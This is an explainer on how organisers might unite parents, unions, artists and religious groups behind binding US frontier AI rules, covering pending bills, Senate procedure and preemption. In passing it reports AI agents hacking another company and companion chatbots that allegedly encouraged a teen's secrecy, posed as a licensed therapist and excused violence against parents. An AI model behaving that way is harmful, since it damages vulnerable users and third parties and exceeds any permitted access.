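# Building coalitions of unlike groups to pass binding rules for frontier AI

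## What a binding frontier AI rule is and how Congress passes one

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop at great cost. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law that sets safety duties for these companies. Many Americans have complaints about them. Parents worry about chatbots, unions about jobs, and artists about the use of their work. Religious groups and conservative populists have other objections, and AI safety advocates fear that a future system could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Each of these groups is a constituency, meaning people with a shared complaint and the organisations that speak for them. Some organisers want to unite the constituencies behind one binding federal rule.

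"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so bills often define the models they cover by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026 by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers that take in and spend more money have greater duties. Under the tiers described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, while a "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better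 methods gave dangerous abilities to models below 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Other bills cover AI systems based on what they can do. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks, but legislators' definitions vary. One pending bill's criteria include the ability to get into secured computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, so existing systems may already meet that criterion. Which models the bill covers would therefore depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

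### Pledges, duties and the kinds of rule

A binding rule is a legal duty on AI developers that a regulator or a court can enforce with penalties. A company that voluntarily pledges to publish and follow a safety plan can rewrite the plan if it becomes inconvenient, with no penalty beyond some bad press. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a plan. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

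The developer would still write the plan, but it would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official. How much the government should decide is disputed. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a range of organisations in a letter urging Senate leaders to let the government, not the companies, set the standards. The signatories granted that the companies had become more open through voluntary agreements, but called those commitments "ultimately only voluntary".

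Binding rules come in several kinds, and most kinds have an example in a pending bill. Many of the examples below come from the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

- Transparency: developers must publish how they assess and manage severe risks, as in the FRONTIER Act.
- Incident reporting: developers must tell the government when something goes badly wrong, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.
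- Outside audits: an independent body checks the developer's work. The FRONTIER Act would also have very large developers retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.
- Liability: injured people or companies can sue. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would let them do so over hacking by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own.
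- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. The FRONTIER Act stops short of this and licenses only the verifiers.
- Power to halt a model: an official can order a developer to stop. The Commerce Secretary could do so under the FRONTIER Act on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical means to shut a system down.
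- Ban: the law forbids a kind of system outright. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and impose a pause, meaning a halt to AI development, on advanced work until a federal safety agency exists.

One bill can easily combine several kinds of rule. The FRONTIER Act alone contains four of the seven, and Senate negotiators discussed a fifth element in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, this was a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block a model's release, subject to challenge in federal court.

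### From committee to signature

A bill starts in committee, and its subject matter decides which one. This is an obstacle for broad bills. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft covering research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill of that breadth would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two sponsors split it up. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By mid-September none of the pieces had reached the House floor. Anyone who wants to protect children, workers and the public in one broad (omnibus) bill faces the same choice between breadth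 and speed.

A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, which Georgetown CCF's *Senate Voting Rules and Budget Reconciliation Explained (Part 1)* (2021) gives as 218 of 435 votes. Getting a bill to the floor is harder, because the majority's leaders control the schedule. In September 2026, when alarm about AI was high, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but debate must end before it can vote. Senators can debate a bill for as long as they like, and using that right to prevent a vote is called a filibuster. The Senate can end debate through a vote called cloture, which normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. According to the Congressional Research Service guide *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators must file a cloture motion, and the vote usually comes on the second day of session after that.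 If cloture succeeds, the Senate can take up to 30 more hours before it must decide. Most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

The mere prospect of a filibuster can lead a bill's sponsors to accept changes they dislike, so the senators who could supply the last few votes for cloture have a large say over the text.

Both chambers must then pass identical wording and send it to the president, who can sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is very hard to get. The House fell short in 2000 and 2016, on budget bills that Presidents Clinton and Obama had vetoed. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a two-year Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the other bills if the current Congress does not pass them before early January 2027.

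### The budget exception

A reconciliation bill can pass the Senate without 60 votes. Reconciliation is a fast procedure for bringing taxes, spending and the debt limit into line with a budget that both chambers have adopted. The law behind it caps Senate debate at 20 hours, so senators don't need cloture to end debate, and a simple majority can pass the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 29 such bills since 1980, of which 24 became law.

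Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but it is hard to use for a frontier AI rule. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only incidentally to some other purpose. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed from the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A duty to report safety incidents would probably fail, because any fines it brought in would be incidental. Conditions on federal money stand a better chance. The Senate's 2025 version of a multiyear moratorium on enforcing state AI laws took that form.

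Reconciliation also produces the "vote-a-rama", a long series of votes on amendments. The 20-hour limit applies to debate but not to amendments, so senators can still propose any number of them after time runs out. Each one usually gets two minutes of explanation and then a vote, generally with no break before the next. Amendments must bear on the bill's subject, but senators have little time to bargain over them, and a recorded vote makes every senator's position public. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium during one of these sessions in July 2025.

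### Federal law over state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and federal law overriding state law on the same matter is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law in express words, or courts can infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023, *Federal Preemption*). The form of preemption matters a great deal for AI because some states already have frontier AI laws.

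Federal preemption of state law has two main forms, floor and ceiling. Suppose Congress requires developers to report a serious incident within seven days, while one state requires a report within 24 hours and another allows 30 days. Floor preemption would override only the weaker 30-day rule and leave the 24-hour rule in force. Ceiling preemption would override both, so the deadline would be seven days everywhere, and the stricter state could not reinstate its 24-hour rule.

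Drafters usually build a floor by adding a savings clause, which preserves state laws that go further (Duke University, 2022). The Clean Water Act, for example, lets states set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced was close to a ceiling within its field. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but let them keep their laws on how people use AI and on protecting minors. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only less stringent state laws, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

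Even a carefully worded preemption clause may not fully protect state law, because the rest of the statute can also override it. The Supreme Court has held that a federal car-safety scheme blocked state lawsuits that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. A coalition that wants to keep state law has reason to watch the whole statute as well as the preemption clause.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

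The one notable restriction Congress has enacted on AI concerns images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, co-led it. The House passed it 409–2 (Senate Commerce Committee, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*).

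The Take It Down Act is a binding rule. Platforms had a year to set up a complaints process, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this, and its guidance puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. In The Straits Times' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford warned that platforms have every incentive to remove material without questioning the request, and that people could use the law against consensual content or political speech.

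The Act is a poor guide to how a frontier rule would fare. It deals with one harm that has identifiable victims, and the FTC's chairman credited Melania Trump's dedication to the cause. It places duties on people who publish images and sites that host them, but a company has no duties under it merely for building the model that made an image.

President Trump signed that law but has been hostile to broader ones. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous, arguing that the country needed a single national framework to keep pace with China. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slower pace of development, Trump said that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute tech companies. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*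 (2026), this suggested that he would not sign new rules. Trump also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Republican leaders in Congress have been less dismissive. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar over the duty of care at the time, and said Congress could guard against the most serious threats without giving up the country's lead in AI.

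The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. A frontier AI bill would therefore need Republican votes in the Senate. Trump would then have to accept the bill, or many more Republicans in both chambers would have to vote to override his veto.

### Blocking and enacting

A blocking coalition, a set of groups that unite against a measure, needs to win at only one point on the route to enactment (a committee, the House floor, 41 senators who refuse cloture, a veto). Its members can have different reasons for opposing the measure and need not agree on what a good AI law would contain. The response to Trump's order against state AI laws shows how loose such an alliance can be. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's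 Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, held that an executive order cannot block states, while California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump of self-enrichment. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also attacked the order.

An enacting coalition unites to pass a measure, so its members have to agree on the text and win at every stage of the legislative process. One way to do this is logrolling, in which groups trade support for each other's provisions. An omnibus bill makes these trades easier to keep because the provisions pass or fail together, but it may also unite the opponents of each one.

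The September letter to the Senate falls between the two kinds. Its signatories, who include the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative research organisation the Institute for Family Studies, agree on mandatory standards, independent evaluation and a federal floor. They did not have to name the agency, the computing threshold or the size of the fines, but bill drafters do, and their choices have changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the June draft, which defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and had auditors check its compliance every six months. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act set the revenue test at $50 million over three years, alongside the $1 billion spending test, and made the audits annual.

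## Finding out what parents, workers and artists want

Anyone negotiating a bill for several constituencies needs to know which provisions each would refuse to give up. The best public evidence is what each constituency's organisations have done when they had to choose, for instance between a strong bill and a weaker rival, or between AI and their other business in Congress. Organisations representing parents, workers and artists have all made such choices since 2025. Most of their demands concern consumer products and workplaces, though a few would apply to the companies that build frontier models.

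### Parents: companion chatbots

Parents complain most about companion chatbots, AI programs that act as a friend, partner or therapist. Two teenagers' suicides have driven their campaign. Sewell Setzer died in 2024 at 14, and his family sued Character AI, whose chatbots play invented characters. Adam Raine was 16, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* summarises both suits. Sewell's family alleges that a chatbot drew him into a sexual attachment and dismissed his references to suicide. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT displaced his family and friends and urged him to hide his thoughts from them.

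Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but the estimate doesn't measure whether the chatbot made them better or worse.

Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took up the parents' demand in the GUARD Act, which they introduced in October 2025. It would bar everyone under 18 from using companion chatbots. Several of its clauses match what parents told senators. According to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, said that a bot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and the bill would forbid consumer chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. Another mother, Mandi Furniss, said a chatbot told her teenager that killing his parents "would be an understandable response"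 to limits on screen time. The bill would make it a crime, with fines of up to $250,000, to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that solicits minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence.

The ban would work through age checks. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it in May 2026, would require providers to freeze every companion account on the day the law took effect. To unlock an account, users would have to prove they are adults with an identity document, or with age information that a bank, app store or device maker already holds. Typing in a birth date would not be enough, and the provider would have to repeat the check periodically. The U.S. Attorney General could seek up to $250,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could ask a court to order the provider to stop.

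The committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, but only after narrowing it. The original made it an offence to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot that posed certain risks to minors. The reported version covers only those who make the chatbot publicly available, so the legal risk would probably fall on the owner of a companion app rather than on a frontier developer that only sold it the model. It also bars the Attorney General from using the act to regulate AI development in general. OpenAI would still have duties because it runs ChatGPT as well as building its models.

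It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to lock teenagers out of ChatGPT. A chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also does at least one of three things: show lasting affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or present itself as a character or a sentient being. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework, so a definition confined to specialised companion apps would not cover the case that brought his parents to the Senate. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the original bill but asked for a stronger definition that would cover the wide range of chatbots already causing harm. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, instead worries that an ambiguous definition would lead cautious companies to block young people from general-purpose tools.

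ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that some companions help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that the ban takes the decision away from parents. The bill has no provision for parental consent. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, called the measure unconstitutional and warned that repeated identity checks would put every American's privacy at risk. A provider can't identify minors without checking adults too, so adults would bear some of the burden of protecting children. The committee partly addressed this by limiting the age checks to companions, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026); the original bill covered all chatbots. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but still had concerns about data security.

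The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a watchdog group, counted more than 60 organisations supporting the GUARD Act. The bereaved parents have a standing none of the other supporters can match. The National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) names Garcia, Furniss and Adam's parents, Matt and Maria Raine, among those present for the committee's vote.

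These parents have also shown what they will not accept. In the week of the vote, Senator Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, offered a milder measure, the CHATBOT Act. It would require companies to build family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots, and it would ban targeted advertising to minors. The families responded, without naming the bill, by rejecting proposals for "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" and proposals that put most of the burden on parents, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Yet the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026) lists Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on both child protection and frontier AI, as an endorser of the CHATBOT Act. Encode's agreement to a compromise on children therefore does not mean that the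 parents agree.

The larger advocacy groups have shown more flexibility. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for families and has negotiated a California ballot measure with OpenAI, praised a New York law of October 2026 as the strongest in the country for children. The law bars chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). For example, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, or encourage the child to keep secrets. Minors can still use chatbots without those features, whereas the GUARD Act would bar them from using companion chatbots at all.

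Some parents' groups also object to what companies do with children's conversations. In August 2026 Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action and ParentsSOS supported the Youth AI Privacy Act. Their letter, EPIC's *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), says children should not have to give up intimate conversations to improve a company's product. That complaint is more closely related to how companies build models than anything in the GUARD Act is. The signatories liked the bill partly because it would leave stricter state laws in force, as the GUARD Act would. Neither these chatbot bills nor the older Kids Online Safety Act, which covers social media, had become law by December 2026.

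### Workers: jobs, surveillance and automated bosses

Unions have a longer list of complaints, and most of it concerns employers. The largest American union federation, the AFL-CIO, to which 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers belong, published its first AI agenda in October 2025. Collective bargaining comes first among the eight priorities in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025): management should negotiate with workers before it brings in new technology. The other demands include these:

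- Job loss: employers must give advance notice of cuts, and displaced workers should get income support and proper retraining.
- Surveillance: workers must know what data employers collect about them and must opt in.
- Automated management: a human must review automated decisions, and workers must be able to appeal over scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing.
- Unsafe systems: testing must take place before and during use, and AI companies and employers that harm workers must face liability with significant financial penalties.

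Testing and liability could bind frontier developers, while the other three items mainly regulate the companies that buy AI. The principles do not cover weapons, loss of control over models or limits on training. Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's union federation, came close to the language of AI safety when she said at the launch that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". But the agenda she was endorsing is about work, copyright, civil rights and elections.

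Unions also have other priorities that compete with AI. After the November 2026 elections, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, set out what labour wants from the new Congress. The top two items, according to *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* (Gruenberg, 2026), were a higher minimum wage and the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and raise the fines for breaking labour law. Shuler's speech addressed AI third, after wages and corporate power, with the words "No robot bosses. No spying bosses."

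Union strategists see the PRO Act as part of the answer to AI. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, an Economic Policy Institute brief in a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. A safety organiser should therefore expect unions to assign their best lobbyists to labour law, and to ask what a frontier bill adds to it.

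In 2026, unions and AI safety groups were among more than 40 organisations that signed a letter asking Congress to centre federal AI legislation on workers (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), along with ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, three groups that work on the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The letter concerns workplace rights and makes no specific demand about frontier models, so the safety groups were endorsing the unions' cause, and we can't tell from it whether the unions would endorse theirs.

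#### Counting the lost jobs

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is the most modest bill to take up the unions' complaint about jobs. Senators Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in July 2026. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. The reports would be quarterly, according to Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*. The act would not prevent layoffs or require employers to bargain over them, and it would cover frontier developers only because they are large employers.

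The case for having employers report AI-related layoffs is that nobody agrees on how many jobs AI has eliminated. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October 2026 that economists had not yet seen major displacement, and that most AI-related layoffs had been in the technology industry. Nearly 80% of Americans in an Associated Press-NORC poll nonetheless thought it extremely or very important to protect workers. Reporting would settle less than its sponsors hope, though, because employers would decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. Maruccia notes that big companies that cut tens of thousands of jobs blamed both AI and cost-cutting, and that some firms later rehired people when the technology disappointed them.

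AI companies support a softer version. The Workforce Transparency Act, from Warner and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, would set up a Labor Department database to which companies could contribute voluntarily, and officials could not hold a refusal against them. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also welcomed the bill, though its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said "we cannot stop there". Warner has sponsored both bills, so a worker representative would want to know which one a proposed coalition means when it promises "transparency about jobs".

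#### Making AI companies pay

Some union leaders want money from the AI industry. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would create a tax on AI usage, a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50% tax on excess profits. The proceeds would go into a fund that could pay for retraining. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) includes endorsements from two union leaders. Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, praised the act as a "Big Tech tax" that would help workers and communities directly, and Sean O'Brien, who leads the Teamsters, emphasized giving working people a say. A House bill would tax AI companies on the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment. One of its sponsors,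 Rep. Casar, is also the House sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence.

These taxes would fall on frontier developers much more directly than any reporting duty. They could also pass the Senate through budget reconciliation, which is largely closed to safety rules. Unions might then win the money without help from safety advocates, if the president signed the bill.

Unions disagree on some issues that touch AI. They are divided over data centres, for example, because building them employs some union members. The Teamsters did not sign the joint letter to Congress. A statement from the AFL-CIO is therefore only a start, and an organiser has to ask each union separately what it wants.

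### Artists: replicas and training data

Artists have two similar complaints that lead to very different laws. Generative AI can imitate a performer's voice or face, and developers have trained their models on songs, books, scripts and images without asking the people who made them. The AFL-CIO has adopted both. Its principles call for protecting voices and likenesses, and for barring developers from training AI on creative works without explicit consent and compensation.

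Several organisations speak for artists. SAG-AFTRA, the main union of American screen actors, joined more than 250 other groups in signing a letter against a federal ban on state AI laws, as Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) records. The Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors signed the unions' letter on workers. The Human Artistry Campaign, which record labels, performers' unions and other creative groups launched in 2023, has called for developers to get permission before they use copyrighted work or a performer's voice and likeness.

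The complaint about replicas has made the most progress. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2026, would give every person, famous or not, a federal property right in their own voice and appearance. The right would cover computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable representations of someone who did not perform, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*. People could license the right during their lifetime but not sell it outright. At present, performers rely on a mixture of state laws and improvised measures. In June 2026, for example, the singer Lionel Richie applied for trademarks on short recordings of himself singing lines such as "Hello, is it me you're looking for?"

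Most enforcement would run through complaints to online platforms. Under the procedure described in Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*, someone who finds an unauthorised replica can demand its removal. The person who posted it can file a counter-notice, for instance because the replica is a parody, and the platform must restore the material if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. A knowingly false counter-notice carries a penalty of at least $25,000. The bill does not cover news reporting, criticism or parody. According to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026), the right could last up to 70 years after death, and a platform that hosts unauthorised replicas could owe up to $750,000 per work.

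The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, though three Republicans raised free-speech concerns and Cruz asked for care with political satire. The bill would also preempt some state law, which may be hard to reconcile with the floor that the writers and voice actors asked for in the workers' letter.

Broadcasters, entertainment companies, child-safety groups and some AI developers all support the NO FAKES Act. Developers can probably accept it because it mainly burdens people who make or host replicas. It would affect a frontier company whose own service generated an unauthorised voice, but it would not regulate the data used to train the company's model.

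Paying for training data would cost developers far more. In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent. Developers generally answer that training is fair use, meaning copying that copyright law allows without permission, and that negotiating with the owners of millions of works would be impractical. Artists reply that the companies can pay for data as they pay for chips.

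Of all the demands that parents, workers and artists make, the demand for consent reaches furthest into frontier development, because it applies before training begins. It would also affect developers well beyond the frontier. A safety law can use computing and spending thresholds to exempt small companies and universities, but a duty to get consent would ordinarily apply to anyone who trains a model. A coalition that took up this demand would gain opponents whom a frontier bill leaves alone. If it refused, and Congress passed the NO FAKES Act separately, some performers might feel that they already had what they wanted.

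### Whether a frontier safety law would be enough

If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, with its safety plans, audits and emergency orders, parents would gain very little. The act's safety duties deal with catastrophes, and the death of one child after months of conversation with a chatbot would hardly count as one. A small company that built a companion app on someone else's model would also fall far below the act's $1 billion spending test. But safety plans and audits would suit the parents' complaint quite well. Adam's Law, a California law of September 2026, requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot and to document how they have reduced them, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Independent auditors then check compliance. Congress could add harm to children to the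 risks that frontier developers must assess. This would cover ChatGPT but not the small apps.

Workers would gain even less. Employers could keep monitoring staff and letting software decide whom to dismiss, because the act places no duties on companies as employers. An emergency order delaying a powerful new model might delay some job losses, but companies already blame existing systems for layoffs.

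Artists would gain almost nothing from the act, because a developer could pass every audit with a model trained on unlicensed songs. The act's transparency rules might help artists if Congress extended them to training data, since musicians and writers who knew what a developer had used would have evidence for a lawsuit or a licence negotiation.

All three groups would therefore have little reason to work for a frontier AI law on its own. They might still support one in exchange for a provision of their own, or decline to oppose one that left state protections in place. An organiser should ask about each possibility separately, because a group that will not lobby for a bill may be willing to stay quiet about it.

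The concessions in the table are inferred from what organisations have accepted elsewhere. The bereaved parents' letter suggests that the first one would meet resistance.

| Group and demand | Legal instrument | Who pays | What the group could concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents: keep minors away from companion chatbots | Ban with age checks, civil penalties and criminal fines (GUARD Act) | Chatbot providers, and adult users who must prove their age | Limits on harmful features and parental controls instead of a complete ban, perhaps for older teenagers only |
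| Workers: a say over AI at work, limits on surveillance and automated decisions, support after job loss | Mandatory layoff reports (AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act), stronger bargaining rights, taxes on AI companies | Employers for reporting and bargaining; AI companies for the taxes | Mandatory reporting now, with bargaining rights and taxes left to separate bills |
| Artists: consent and payment for replicas and for training data | Property right in voice and likeness (NO FAKES Act); a right to sue over unlicensed training | Makers and hosts of replicas; AI developers for training licences | Disclosure of training data instead of prior consent for each work |

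## Finding out what religious groups, conservative populists and safety advocates want

Parents, workers and artists can point to harm a company has already done to people like them. Religious groups, conservative populists and AI safety advocates have broader objections, about what human beings are worth, who should hold power, and whether people will stay in charge of the machines they build. The safety advocates came to the subject through frontier models, while religious groups and populists came to it through concerns about children, work and the powers of the states. The documents they have signed so far are the best guide to how much of a frontier rule they already want.

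### Religious groups: machines in the place of persons

Churches that disagree about much else agree that God gave human beings a dignity that does not depend on what they can do. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention adopted a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which describes human worth as based on God's image and "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". On this view, a machine that outperforms people does not reduce their worth, but it is wrong to treat people as replaceable or to give a lonely child a machine for a friend.

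Some religious leaders conclude from this that Congress should pass laws. Others ask only that the people who build and use AI show restraint, which does not commit a church to lobbying for anything.

#### Southern Baptists

The Southern Baptist position is mostly a call for restraint. The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the country, with over 13 million members in roughly 50,000 churches, according to its policy arm, the ERLC (2024). In 2023 its delegates called on leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use these technologies with the utmost care and discernment". Regulation was only one of the four activities they listed, and they named no law, agency or forbidden practice. The ERLC then asked members of Congress to "develop policy solutions", again in general terms.

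More recent Southern Baptist texts have dealt with church life. In June 2026, Lifeway Christian Resources (2026), the convention's publishing arm, published a statement on AI in ministry urging Christians to resist "efficiency and convenience at any cost". At that month's annual meeting, delegates adopted a resolution on the physically gathered church in a digital age. The chairman of the resolutions committee told Baptist Press that the resolution had been "very important to prioritize".

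The 2023 resolution gives a reason not to open a conversation with human extinction. It says that AI will "surpass human ability in particular ways", but it also affirms that God will bring the world to "its appropriate end" and that no technology can usurp God's power. A Southern Baptist may hear a forecast of extinction by machine as a challenge to that belief. Starting with the duty to protect one's neighbours avoids this problem.

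#### Evangelicals

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), which speaks for many evangelical denominations, asks for laws on AI. It lists three kinds of work in Washington: defending states' right to regulate AI, supporting laws against explicit AI-made images, and urging guardrails so that chatbots do not reinforce "self-harm, addictive or exploitative patterns".

Its president, Walter Kim, signed a fuller statement in June 2025, a letter from the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) to congressional leaders opposing the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The signatories also included an imam, the leaders of a Latino evangelical network and Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They supported "a strong federal framework" that would protect children, victims of fake sexual images and workers subject to opaque algorithms, and strengthen the states' powers. They did not mention weapons,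 dangerous capabilities or audits of frontier models.

They also wrote that the call before Congress was "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos". That would make it awkward for Kim to endorse a freeze on AI development. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the AI chief executives called for a slower pace, so it is worth asking the signatories whether they still agree with it.

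Evangelical leaders work as much on voluntary ethics as on legislation. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* describes a multifaith meeting in 2026 where participants reaffirmed five principles, including transparency and human dignity. They also launched Moral Compass, a programme to train religious leaders and develop tools that measure AI systems against religious values, though no company has to submit to the measurement.

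#### Catholics

Catholic leaders have come closest to asking for a binding rule on the companies themselves. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, called for robust regulation of AI in May 2026. In October the pope told researchers at the Vatican that the principles were known but the institutions to enforce them were missing. According to AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, he proposed "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability" so that people could examine and challenge decisions about developing AI. This is close to what supporters of outside audits want, although the pope had international bodies in mind.

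The pope's reasoning also overlaps with safety advocates'. In a post quoted in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), Leo valued a reliable system above a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". He also encouraged governments to move towards banning weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, a subject that American frontier bills do not cover.

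The U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) is responsible for lobbying Congress. In June 2025, six of its committee chairmen asked Congress for "a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles" in their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025). The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) lists their specific requests: human oversight of employment decisions and of weapons, protection for children online, and public accountability when government uses AI. The bishops also warned about data centres' use of water and electricity.

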